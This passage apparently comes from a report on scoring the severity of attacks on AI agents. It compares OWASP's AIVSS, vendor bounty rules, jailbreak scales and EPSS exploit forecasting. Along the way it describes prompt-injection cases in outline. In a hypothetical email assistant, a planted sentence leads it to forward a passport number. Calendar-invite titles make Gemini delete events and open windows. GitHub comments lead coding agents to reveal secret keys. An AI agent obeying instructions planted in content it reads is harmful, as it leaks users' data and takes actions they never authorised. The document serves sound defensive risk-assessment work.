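OWASP justifies this by calling the distance between a proof of concept and an active attack "negligible" for agents. It argues that prompt injections are often written in ordinary language, so an attacker has nothing to compile or adapt to a particular machine, and that attackers increasingly have AI systems that can write a working exploit from a description of a vulnerability. Both reasons concern how easily someone could turn a demonstration into an attack, and only evidence from real attacks can show whether attackers actually do so.

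The argument about ordinary language is also a reason to doubt the 0.50 for unreported vulnerabilities. If the email assistant obeys one plain sentence, an attacker could think of that sentence without reading a researcher's report. A published report would help by confirming that the attack works, but it would not supply a missing skill. By that reasoning, the figure for an unreported weakness in an agent should be closer to the other two.

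The multiplier matters more when the CVSS base score is further below 10. With a base score of 5.0 and a factor sum of 8, for example, the agent's features can add at most 4 points (5 × 0.8). They add all 4 if the vulnerability has been attacked, 3.88 if there is a proof of concept, and 2 if it is unreported. The table compares this case with the email assistant and two cases from OWASP's examples, assuming no effective defenses.

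| Case | CVSS base | Factor sum | Unreported | Proof of concept | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant slowly steered toward inaccurate answers | 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.7 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) | 7.2 (High) |
| Illustrative agent | 5.0 | 8 | 7.0 (High) | 8.9 (High) | 9.0 (Critical) |
| Email assistant | 6.0 | 5 | 7.0 (High) | 7.9 (High) | 8.0 (High) |
| Agent with access to internal code tools | 9.4 | 9 | 9.7 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) |

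At a base score of 9.4, the three cases differ by at most 0.2 after rounding, so whether anyone has attacked barely affects the score. In the illustrative case, a proof of concept and a real attack differ by 0.12 points before rounding, but the label changes from High to Critical. OWASP tells analysts to ignore differences within a severity band and act on differences between bands, so a team following that advice would treat the two cases differently, even though the scheme's rationale is that the gap between them hardly matters.

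Like exploit maturity in CVSS version 4.0, the multiplier does not include a value for a demonstration that barely works. A proof of concept requires functional exploit code or a detailed walkthrough, and "unreported" means that the vulnerability is only theoretical. Most programmers may not call an email that succeeds 3 times in 100 functional, but those successes show that the vulnerability isn't only theoretical. If the researcher publishes the email with a description of her test, that is arguably a detailed walkthrough, and the assistant gets the full 0.97.

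The demonstration would often make no difference to the score, because OWASP tells analysts to use 0.97 by default. All ten of its worked examples do so, including hypothetical ones. A demonstration raises the score only if the analyst had chosen to rate the vulnerability as unreported.

### How a low success rate can enter the score anyway

OWASP recognizes that an attack on an agent may succeed only some of the time, and says analysts should therefore consider probability as well as exploitability. Its formula has no input for probability, but an analyst could reflect a low success rate in two of the existing inputs, which would have opposite effects on the score.

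Non-determinism is one of these factors. OWASP treats unpredictable behavior as a danger, so an agent that occasionally obeys an injected instruction can score higher than one whose behavior varies less. For the email assistant, changing the non-determinism rating from 0.5 to 1 raises the score from 7.7 to 7.9. The 100 test runs don't show which rating is right, because each used a different conversation history and the factor concerns different results from identical inputs. A perfectly reliable attack would not necessarily get a lower overall score, because the analyst might then remove the attack requirement from the CVSS rating, which would raise the base score.

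The other input is the mitigation factor, which is 1.00 for weak or absent defenses, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The developer trained the assistant to resist injected instructions, and it did so in 97 runs. An analyst could call that a partial mitigation, which would lower the score from 7.9 to 6.6, or Medium. But the factor would still be 0.83 if the training had stopped only half of the attempts. An analyst who had already counted the failed attempts in the CVSS base score would also be counting them twice.

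Strong mitigation has a much bigger effect. Because the factor multiplies the whole score, no vulnerability with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so even a 10.0 becomes Medium. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, which rules out Critical. The mitigation factor can take the total well below the CVSS score, even though OWASP describes that score as a floor on which the agent's features build. The agent with internal code tools, for example, has a CVSS base score of 9.4 but would get 6.6 on AIVSS with strong mitigation.

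To claim strong mitigation, an assessor has to show that the defenses are effective, validated and consistently enforced, which is a demanding standard if assessors apply it strictly. However, a company that wants to avoid a High rating has more to gain from disputing the mitigation input than from disputing any demonstration. Strong mitigation would lower the email assistant's score by 2.6 points, while treating the published email as unreported would lower it by 0.9.

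### What the numbers in AIVSS measure

OWASP says that the scheme's designers agreed on the 0.67 as a provisional value, and that it will calibrate the value once organizations report how well their defenses work. The argument for a threat multiplier of 0.97 also doesn't yet include a measured rate at which demonstrations become attacks. The ten factors count equally, although an agent's ability to send money and its use of plain language probably don't matter to exactly the same degree.

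The ratings also leave room for judgement. In the example with a CVSS base of 2.1, an attacker uses prompt injection over a long period to shift an online assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP rates self-modification at 1 because the assistant updates its own goals. But under OWASP's rubric, a 1 is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, while agents that can change only their own prompts or settings get 0.5. A rating of 0.5 looks at least as defensible, and it would lower the final score from 7.1 (High) to 6.7 (Medium).

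AIVSS also produces few low scores. The CVSS base scores of the ten worked examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 and include three Medium ratings and one Low. On AIVSS, seven of the examples are Critical and three are High. OWASP says that the agent's features can reorder vulnerabilities substantially, but in these examples only two change places, and both end up Critical. A security team that prioritizes by severity band would have less information than with CVSS.

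This happens because the formula adds the most to vulnerabilities with the lowest CVSS base scores. Taken literally, it would give 7.8 to a flaw with a base score of zero and a published demonstration, if the agent's factor sum were 8. Such a score reflects the agent more than the flaw. OWASP partly acknowledges this, advising that the agent's tools, memory or autonomy be restricted when most of the score comes from the agent's features. That is sensible for prompt injection, which a developer may never be able to patch completely. It also means that the main lesson of a high AIVSS score, that the agent should be restricted, is often clear before anyone has demonstrated anything.

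### Ratings that depend on what the attacker gets

Microsoft rates a prompt injection with a short table instead of a formula. If an attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, the rating is Critical. If the user has to click at least once, the rating is Important, one level lower. Problems that concern only the content of a model's output, such as hate speech or false information, get no severity rating. Staff decide only whether they are in scope for investigation.

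The email assistant's flaw would probably be rated Important, because the assistant leaks data only after the user asks for a summary. If it summarized new mail automatically, the flaw would be Critical. Neither the attack's single plain sentence nor its 3% success rate would change which row of the table applies. The table does not show how Microsoft weighs ease of exploitation, so the low success rate might lower the rating, or the simplicity of the email might raise it.

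These ratings are guidelines, and real cases may differ. Rankiteo's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Steal Data* describes SearchLeak, an attack that combined three weaknesses to take emails, files and login codes after one click on a link. A one-click attack would probably be rated Important under the table, but Rankiteo reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak the maximum severity. Microsoft may have applied different criteria because the attack also used weaknesses other than prompt injection.

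The current version of Google's bug bounty program, which SQ Magazine dates to 6 October 2025, also pays by outcome. According to SecurityWeek, data theft earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in others, while changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product earns up to $20,000. SQ Magazine's examples of data theft include getting Gemini to summarize a user's private emails and send them out, which is very close to what happened in 3 of the researcher's runs. Her crude email would therefore qualify for the data theft reward, or for the higher one if it had made a flagship assistant delete messages.

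Polish does affect the payment through bonuses. VPNHub quotes Google as saying that bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a $20,000 reward to as much as $30,000. A hidden one-sentence instruction is unlikely to be novel by now, but a careful report of a crude attack, with 100 runs and a clear count of failures, could still qualify for the quality bonus. Rewards are an imperfect guide to severity, since a company may pay more for reports it wants to encourage.

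Both companies have required reliability for other kinds of AI vulnerability. Microsoft recognizes attacks that infer a model's training data only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy. In an earlier set of criteria, Google (2023) accepted inputs that fool a classifier if an attacker could "reliably trigger" a mistake in a security control. It rejected incorrect outputs that offered no compelling attack scenario.

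A low success rate matters less for data theft by prompt injection than for attacks that guess whether someone's medical record was in the training data. An attacker gains little from guesses that are often wrong, because the right ones can't easily be told from the wrong ones. With prompt injection, a low success rate makes theft less frequent, but once an assistant forwards a passport number, the attacker can use it however many earlier attempts failed.

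Rating by outcome is difficult when a demonstration has a harmless effect. If the researcher had made the assistant send the word "hello" to a stranger, Microsoft's staff would have to decide whether that shows an attacker can take privileged actions or only change the output. The CVSS instruction to score a reasonable worst case would help them decide. Under Google's categories, a researcher's safest course is to demonstrate the theft itself, using invented data.

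### When a simple attack gets a higher rating

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) uses a scheme in which an attack's simplicity directly raises its rating. The researchers adapted the scheme from a security standard for cars and used it to rate their own attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. They wanted partly to correct what they saw as a common belief in the industry that attacking a real AI product takes expert knowledge, expensive hardware and inside access.

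The scheme combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, to safety and to privacy. Likelihood is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, with higher numbers for easier attacks. Almost all of the attacks that Nassi and colleagues carried out got the same ratings:

| Likelihood factor | What the attack needed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
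| Expertise | The computing skills of a graduate | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The user's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | Something users often do, such as asking about recent mail | 2 |

The average is 2.5, which falls in the top band, "very likely" (2.4 and above). The email assistant attack needs the same things, so its average would be at least as high. Nassi and colleagues rate the theft of emails or passwords as critical for privacy, and a passport number seems no less sensitive. The overall risk would be Critical, the scheme's highest rating.

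If the same theft had required an AI expert and several weeks of preparation, the average would fall to 2.0 and the risk rating to Very High. Lowering the rating for attacks that take more effort makes sense if the aim is to measure how many people could carry them out. It would be misleading if the expert's version worked every time and the simple one hardly ever did, because none of the six factors measures how often an attack succeeds.

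Adding a seventh factor for reliability would not change much. If the email scored 0 on it, the average would be 2.14, which would make the attack "likely" instead of "very likely" but leave its risk at Very High. Averaging handles reliability poorly, since an attack that never works can still score high if it is easy to attempt. Multiplying by the success rate would avoid that, but the rating would then depend heavily on how well the researcher wrote the email.

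In Nassi and colleagues' scheme, the "likelihood/practicality" factors describe what an attack requires, not how many people want to carry it out or how much money they could make. A "very likely" attack is therefore one that a motivated person could easily attempt, not necessarily one that someone will attempt.

A harmless effect does lower the rating in this scheme. Nassi and colleagues used the titles of calendar invitations to make Gemini delete an event and open the windows of an apartment. The method was much the same both times, but they rated the impact of the deletion as minor, which made it a Medium risk in their matrix. They rated the impact of opening the windows as critical, because someone might photograph the resident through them, and that made it a Critical risk. A rating based only on the deletion would therefore be too low.

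Google's response suggests that vendors can take such attacks seriously while describing them modestly. In a statement included in Nassi and colleagues' paper, the company calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of them working on their own accounts. It also says it began a focused, high-priority effort to fix the problems. The fixes included asking users to confirm sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and improving detection of injected instructions.

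### Scales for jailbreaks

Rating schemes for jailbreaks pay more attention to how good the result is. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* comes from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI, and scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak defeats, and BM is the share of tested models it defeats. RT, or retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the forbidden output, from 0 to 1. In 0din's example, a jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 0.8, scores 6.95.

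If the same jailbreak produced only vague answers, with an average quality of 30%, the score would drop to 5.45. If it worked on only one subject and could not be adapted to others, 0din would set retargetability to zero, and the score would fall from 6.95 to 4.95. In a separate post, 0din explains that it gives retargeting this weight because attackers take a technique that works for one kind of harm and try it on others. The formula does not include the prompt's length or the skill needed to write it.

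JEF also addresses demonstrations on weak models. To qualify for a bounty, a jailbreak must work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral and Cohere, whose models 0din found too willing to break content rules. It must also reach a quality threshold on standard tests, usually 70%. These are reasonable ways to filter out demonstrations that show little more than that the target model is permissive.

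JEF would give the email assistant flaw a very low score. Forwarding a passport number produces no forbidden text, so fidelity and retargetability would both be zero. 0din caps its counts at five vendors and 31 models, so if the email worked on one of each, the score would be about 0.5. That doesn't show the flaw is minor, because JEF is meant for a different kind of attack. But its ideas of counting vendors and testing other targets could carry over. An injected sentence that hijacks assistants from several vendors, and can make them send money as well as forward mail, is more serious than one that works on a single product and a single task.

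A newer proposal from Anthropic deals with unreliable results explicitly. Quartz (2026) reports that the company was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after an episode involving export controls on its models showed that the industry had no consistent way to judge jailbreaks. The early draft rates jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks on five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors add up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it.

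Suppose a jailbreak consists of one public sentence and gets a model to write attack code, most of which does not work. Anthropic would lower its score for capability, because an expert would still have to pick out the code that works. But it would get the full score for being easy to find, and probably a high one for being easy to use. The scheme therefore scores a simple method and a poor result separately, while a single "proof of concept" category combines these two kinds of crudeness.

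The email assistant would fall outside this scale as well, since the attacker gains someone's data but no new hacking skill. The draft's rules for exceptions are more relevant. The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic would allow them to raise it when one output is dangerous enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, or when a jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that fixing it will take a long time. A similar exception in a scale for agents would cover many prompt injections, including ones that work only 3 times in 100.

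## Does published exploit code predict attacks on ordinary software?

Published exploit code is one of the best public signs that attackers will target a software vulnerability, but most vulnerabilities with public code never appear in records of attacks. Among CVEs published from 2009 to 2018, attackers exploited about 22% of those with public code and about 3% of the others. Code that achieves the full attack is a stronger sign than code that only crashes a program, but the two can be hard to tell apart in the first days after disclosure. Much of the evidence comes from the developers of EPSS, which forecasts attacks on ordinary software.

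### How EPSS makes a forecast

EPSS gives every CVE a probability that someone's sensors will record an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. The scores are free and updated daily. If 100 vulnerabilities each score 0.05, about five should show exploitation activity in those 30 days.

The forecasts come from a statistical model that compares each vulnerability with earlier ones. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which used 1,477 facts about each CVE. These include the vendor, the type of flaw, the CVSS metrics, the age of the entry and the number of recent mentions on Twitter. Three record whether exploit code is available on Exploit-DB (a public archive), on GitHub (a code-sharing site) or in Metasploit (a toolkit whose exploits run with little further work).

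The model learns which facts matter from examples of vulnerabilities that attackers did and did not use. Four organizations supplied these from sensors on computer networks and from honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks. Between July 2016 and December 2022, they recorded activity against 12,243 of 192,035 CVEs, or 6.4%. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted computer doesn't have the vulnerability. The sensors mostly look for known patterns, so they miss attacks that nobody has written a pattern for.

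The software builds a series of decision trees from these examples, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on a year of data ending in October 2022 and used it to forecast exploitation in December. The predicted probabilities closely matched the actual rates. Published exploit code contributed more to the scores than any other category of information, although the most influential single fact was the number of references in the CVE entry.

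Nobody can easily follow all those trees by hand, but the first version of EPSS was a formula that fitted in a spreadsheet. It forecast exploitation within a year of publication. Jacobs and Roytman, in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, give it as:

Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

L starts at −6.18, and the analyst adds a weight for each fact that applies. Proof-of-concept code adds 1.50, and weaponized code, such as a Metasploit module, adds 2.00. If the flaw is in a Microsoft product, the analyst adds 2.44. The table shows the formula's results for a flaw that lets an attacker run code remotely and has three references in its CVE entry.

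| Product | No public code | Proof of concept | Proof of concept and weaponized code |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a vendor with no weight of its own | 1.8% | 7.7% | 38% |
| From Microsoft | 18% | 49% | 88% |

In both rows, the proof of concept multiplies the odds of exploitation by about 4.5. Exploitation remains unlikely for the first product but becomes about as likely as not for Microsoft's. The same demonstration can therefore justify very different levels of concern, depending on how attractive the target already was.

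### How well the forecasts work

A security team can use coverage, efficiency and effort to judge a rule for choosing which vulnerabilities to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that the team would have to fix. Fixing everything gives perfect coverage but very low efficiency.

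*Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) compared a common rule of fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more against an EPSS rule tuned to reach about the same coverage. The test used about 239,000 CVEs and the exploitation recorded over the following 30 days.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | About the same | 47% |

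Both rules miss about a quarter of the exploited vulnerabilities, but the CVSS rule requires fixing about 121,000 vulnerabilities, compared with about 14,000 for the EPSS rule. The CVSS rule still beats chance, since picking half of all CVEs at random would cover only about half of the exploited ones.

The comparison is a little unfair to CVSS, which isn't meant to forecast attacks. The comparison also gives every exploited vulnerability equal weight, whether attackers used it to deface one website or to shut down hospitals. A team still needs a measure of harm alongside the forecast.

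EPSS version 5 followed on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares how well versions 4 and 5 rank exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. On the measure it uses, a perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. On data from 4 May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 0.514. Part of the work on version 5 was improving the classifier for published exploit code. Empirical Security trains the model, so these results come from its own tests, as did Jacobs's in 2025.

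Version 3 scored 0.78 on what seems to be the same measure in December 2022, but that doesn't mean the forecasts have got worse. The later versions ranked many more CVEs, and version 4 began to count malware and activity on individual computers as well as network attacks.

### How much public code raises the chance of an attack

*Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,976 CVEs published from 2009 to 2018. Of these, 9,726 (12.8%) had public exploit code and 4,183 (5.5%) had recorded exploitation. About half of the exploited CVEs, or 2,100, had public code. Exploitation was therefore recorded for about 22% of the CVEs with code (2,100 of 9,726) and about 3% of those without it (2,100 of 66,250).

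That is a sevenfold difference, which agrees with the "as much as 7 times" in *GitHub*, a post by the Cyentia Institute, the research firm that supplied exploit data for EPSS. Compared with the average rate for all CVEs, the increase is fourfold, from 5.5% to 22%.

AIVSS treats a proof of concept as almost equivalent to an active attack. If that is right for AI agents, they differ greatly from ordinary software, where 78% of vulnerabilities with public exploit code had no recorded attack.

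The kind of code also matters. The next table shows Jacobs and colleagues' results for three exploit collections, with the highest CVSS score for comparison. Elliot is a commercial toolkit for attacking web applications.

| Group of CVEs | Number | Share exploited | Share of all exploited CVEs in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on Exploit-DB | 9,055 | 17.9% | 38.8% |
| Code in Elliot | 285 | 34.4% | 2.3% |
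| Code in Metasploit | 1,208 | 63.2% | 18.2% |
| CVSS score of 10 | 4,686 | 16.8% | 18.8% |

An entry on Exploit-DB is about as good a sign of exploitation as a CVSS score of 10. Exploit-DB's users often have to edit or compile the code before it works, while Metasploit's users can run an exploit from a menu. The difference in exploitation rates between the two would make sense if convenience mattered to attackers. But Jacobs and colleagues could not tell whether Metasploit's modules lead to attacks or its contributors are good at picking vulnerabilities that attackers want.

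Evidence on timing suggests that publishing exploit code helps attackers. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* analyzed CVEs from 2017 to 2020 with data from nearly 500 organizations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started 98 days earlier on average, and defenders fixed the vulnerabilities about 10 days more slowly. This doesn't prove that early publication helps attackers, because researchers may publish early when they think attackers already know about a flaw.

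About half of the exploited vulnerabilities had no public exploit code, so the absence of code is much less informative than its presence. Some attackers write their own exploits or get them privately.

The base rates also depend heavily on how people count. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) searched two common repositories and found public exploit code for only 4.1% of CVEs within a year of publication. An earlier report, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, put the share with exploit code at 23% and the share with observed exploitation at 2%. Different repositories, waiting periods and definitions of an exploit could all contribute to the gap between 4.1% and 23%. An analyst should therefore take the share with exploit code and the share exploited from the same study.

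When exploit code does appear, it usually appears quickly. Householder and colleagues found a median of two days but a mean of 91, because some exploits appear very late. A first week without exploit code is therefore mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a later exploit.

### Telling a functional exploit from a weak one

A proof of concept often only crashes or freezes the program, which shows that the bug is real. A functional exploit achieves everything the vulnerability allows, such as taking control of the computer. CVSS dropped this distinction from exploit maturity in version 4.0, but the distinction matters for predicting what attackers will be able to do.

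Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, tried to predict which vulnerabilities would get a functional exploit within a year. They trained a neural network on 48,709 proofs of concept and a large collection of technical write-ups. Besides whether a proof of concept existed, the network used features of its contents, including the length of the code, how many paths it could take, which outside functions it called and the words in its comments. A variable called "shellcode", for example, suggests that the programmer was already trying to run commands and not just cause a crash.

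The test covered vulnerabilities disclosed between 2010 and 2020, using what was public 30 days after disclosure. At a setting that identified 60% of the vulnerabilities with functional exploits, 86% of the method's positive predictions were correct, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. For the CVSS version 3 exploitability score, that figure was at most 19% at any setting. The existence of a proof of concept was a weak signal, so most of what an analyst can learn from a crude demonstration is in its details.

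Those details can be hard to interpret, since complicated code may mean either that the bug is hard to exploit or that the author has already done much of the work. Demonstrations without any code can also be serious. Among vulnerabilities whose proof of concept was only text, 47% had a functional exploit, compared with 30% of those whose proof of concept was written in the programming language C. One likely reason is that some flaws, particularly in websites, need only a line or two of typed input. The mix of vulnerabilities probably explains much of the difference, but an analyst shouldn't dismiss a demonstration because it is written in prose.

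Suciu and colleagues also found that predictions improved quickly. On the day of disclosure, a vulnerability with no functional exploit typically ranked above 44% of those that had one or would get one. Ten days later it ranked above only 14%. Predictions improved little after that, so it seems worthwhile to look at a demonstration again after about ten days.

A functional exploit doesn't guarantee attacks. Suciu and colleagues counted 32,093 vulnerabilities with functional exploits but found evidence of use in the wild for only 4,084 vulnerabilities. The gap is large, though both figures are incomplete because attackers don't announce their tools.

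### React2Shell

React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) let anyone on the internet run commands on certain web servers without logging in. The flaw was in the server components of React, a popular toolkit for building websites. After its disclosure on 3 December 2025, many poor-quality exploits appeared just as real attacks began.

Baines (2025), in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, describes the first wave of published exploits as almost entirely useless and AI-generated. Miggo's *Red Herrings and AI Slop* reports that many early demonstrations ran only because their writers had replaced parts of the server with imitations. The conditions these demonstrations needed do not occur in real applications.

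A researcher published a working exploit on the afternoon of 4 December. By the next day, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a Metasploit module was available and CISA had added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. By noon on 10 December, Baines's company had reviewed 255 exploits on GitHub and rejected 127 of them. One that it accepted could install a tool that real attackers use to keep control of a server without leaving files on its disk.

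Attackers did not wait for working code before targeting React2Shell. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* (2025) reports scanning and attempted exploitation within hours of the disclosure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* (2025), Amazon's cloud division saw many attackers trying public proofs of concept that don't work against real systems. These failed attempts can still raise the exploitation count in EPSS, which records attempts whether or not they succeed.

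Some attackers also improved their exploits. Botcrawl's *China-Nexus Hackers Rapidly Exploit React2Shell Vulnerability*, a less established source, describes one group that sent more than 100 requests in 52 minutes and kept changing them to make the exploit more reliable. Later in the month, Ullrich (2025), in *Maybe a Little Bit More Interesting React2Shell Exploit*, saw attackers trying a wider range of addresses on each site and guessed that they were running out of easy targets. The attacks also caused damage. Kino and Yano (2026), in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, describe a compromise involving several groups and warn that a visibly defaced website may hide something more serious.

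The first few React2Shell exploits available on 3 December were broken, but within a day the flaw had proved to be a real threat. The broken code was almost no guide to whether the flaw was exploitable. It did show that many people were interested in the flaw, and such interest can help predict attacks.

Genuine exploits are difficult to identify automatically. Cyentia Institute's early classifier for GitHub could find 53% of them while misclassifying 10% of other repositories as exploits. To find 96%, it had to misclassify half of the other repositories. The improved classifier behind EPSS version 5 should do better, but a sudden flood of plausible AI-generated code is hard for any such system to sort.

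### MD5, Rowhammer and Spectre

React2Shell went from disclosure to mass exploitation in days, but other demonstrations have taken years to become practical attacks. MD5 reduces a file to a short fingerprint, and its security depends on nobody being able to make two different files with the same fingerprint. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced different inputs with matching fingerprints, but the inputs were meaningless data, so the practical danger was easy to doubt.

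By the end of 2008, another team of researchers had refined the technique enough to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust, using about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. In 2012, investigators discovered that the espionage malware Flame had used an MD5 collision to appear to be signed by Microsoft. Its creators used a variant of the attack that was not in the public research, so they must have had considerable expertise of their own.

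Rowhammer also started as a laboratory result, and researchers steadily improved it. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows of the memory chip. In 2015 Google researchers used the effect to give an ordinary program full control of a computer. Others later carried out the attack from a web page and on phones, and found ways around the defenses that chip makers added.

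Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the way processors run instructions ahead of time. A malicious program can use the traces this leaves to work out data it has no permission to read. Academics have published many variants since then, but there is little known criminal use of either Rowhammer or Spectre.

What the attacker stood to gain is a better explanation for the difference. A forged Microsoft signature was extremely useful to a well-funded spying operation and hard to get otherwise. Rowhammer depends on the target's particular memory chips, and Spectre usually reads data slowly, while most criminals can get what they want with a stolen password. The quality of the first demonstration doesn't explain the difference, because researchers made all three attacks much more practical.

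We can also conclude less from the lack of known Rowhammer and Spectre attacks than we could for React2Shell. Both take place inside a computer, so the network sensors that detected React2Shell attacks within hours would probably miss them. Vendors also put a lot of work into defenses, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them.

The MD5 case shows a limit of forecasts like EPSS's. A 30-day forecast could have correctly given MD5 a very low probability of exploitation in 2004, and every month for years afterward. Those forecasts would not have helped an organization decide whether to keep MD5 in a product that would be used for a decade.

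### Criticisms of EPSS

Version 2 of EPSS estimated the probability that an exploitation attempt would trigger a detection pattern on a network whose owner shared data with one of two companies. CERT/CC (2022), a center that coordinates vulnerability reports, objected to calling this the probability of exploitation "in the wild". Only about 10% of CVEs had a detection pattern, so the other 90% could not count as exploited even if attackers exploited them.

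CERT/CC suspected that the sensors mostly represented ordinary offices, and noted that EPSS gave low scores to some flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices. It also objected that few people could see the code and data behind the scores. EPSS covers only vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier, so it can't help with misconfigurations or flaws that a vendor hasn't yet disclosed.

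The developers have dealt with part of this. Version 3 drew on four data sources, and version 4 added malware activity and detections on individual computers. In their 2023 paper, Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors are biased toward network attacks and poorly suited to medical devices and industrial equipment, but they argue that the data plausibly represents mass exploitation. That defense is reasonable for a company worried about internet-wide attacks, but less useful to an organization that expects a skilled attacker to target it specifically.

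The problem with detection patterns may also inflate the sevenfold difference between CVEs with and without public code. Security companies can write a pattern more easily when published code shows them what an attack looks like, so attacks on vulnerabilities without public code may go unnoticed more often. The size of this effect is unknown.

A second criticism concerns vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. EPSS does not take past exploitation as an input, so Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST paper, argue that its scores for such vulnerabilities are too low. They propose a metric called LEV, which combines a vulnerability's past EPSS scores into a probability that someone has already observed its exploitation:

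LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day period, and the last score is reduced if its period is incomplete. The product is the chance that the flaw was not exploited in any period. One flaw in a WordPress add-on never had an EPSS score above 0.16, but its scores over 20 periods combined into an LEV of 0.70. Mell and Spring suggest using 1 for any vulnerability on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the higher of the EPSS score and the LEV for the rest.

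The EPSS team says, in a reply that Mell and Spring reproduce, that it left out past exploitation deliberately. When the developers tried adding it, the model relied on it so heavily that it gave low scores to everything without a recorded attack, so it was reacting to attacks instead of predicting them. The team advises people who have evidence of exploitation to trust that evidence over the score. Mell and Spring accept that the design is not a mistake, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do when the evidence is incomplete.

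LEV may be too high for many vulnerabilities, even though Mell and Spring present it as a lower bound. Suppose 100 vulnerabilities each have an EPSS score of 0.05 every month for a year. If attackers use a new random five each month, about 46 will have been attacked by the end of the year, as the formula predicts. But if attackers use the same five every month, the monthly scores are just as accurate and only five will have been attacked. Attackers do tend to reuse exploits that work, as Mell and Spring point out.

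The formula implies that 14.6% of all 273,979 CVEs with scores have had observed exploitation, more than double the 6.4% that Jacobs and colleagues recorded up to 2022. Some of the gap could come from sensors that EPSS doesn't use, and some from the formula's assumptions. Mell and Spring say that the margin of error is unknown and that they need exploitation data from industry to measure it. They also found that less than 60% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's KEV list had an LEV above 0.1, so attackers had used many that the formula rated unlikely to have been exploited.

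## Can attacks on AI agents be forecast in the same way?

Methods like EPSS should work for ordinary bugs in the software around an AI agent, which attackers already exploit, but they do not yet work for model-level weaknesses, such as a tendency to obey instructions planted in an email. EPSS relies on each CVE being a stable subject for a forecast, on records of which CVEs attackers have used, on sensors that detect many of the attacks, and on a near future that resembles the recent past. Model-level weaknesses meet none of these conditions well. Better records and sensors seem achievable, but deciding what to forecast is harder.

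### What the forecast would be about

A CVE normally refers to specific versions of one product. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for AI companies that find bugs with their own models. It calls for reproducible evidence, a repository or download that identifies the product, and the best available information on affected versions.

The email assistant in the running example is poorly suited to this kind of forecasting. Customers can't download it, and the company may replace the model without a version number. A different wording of the researcher's email might work more often than 3 times in 100, or never. If the same model also runs in a calendar assistant and a browser, it isn't clear whether to count one vulnerability or three.

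The forecast can change greatly depending on what is counted. Suppose a weakness affects 20 products and has 50 known attack wordings, and this month attackers use one wording against each of two products. The exploitation rate is 100% if the weakness is counted as a single item, 10% if each product is counted separately, and 0.2% if each combination of product and wording is counted. All three figures are correct, but a security team would react to them very differently.

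This difficulty also arises in practice. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes "Comment and Control", an attack that the security engineer Aonan Guan found with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers. They planted instructions in GitHub titles and comments, and coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub read the text and revealed secret access keys. Guan thinks the same pattern probably works on email agents and other products.

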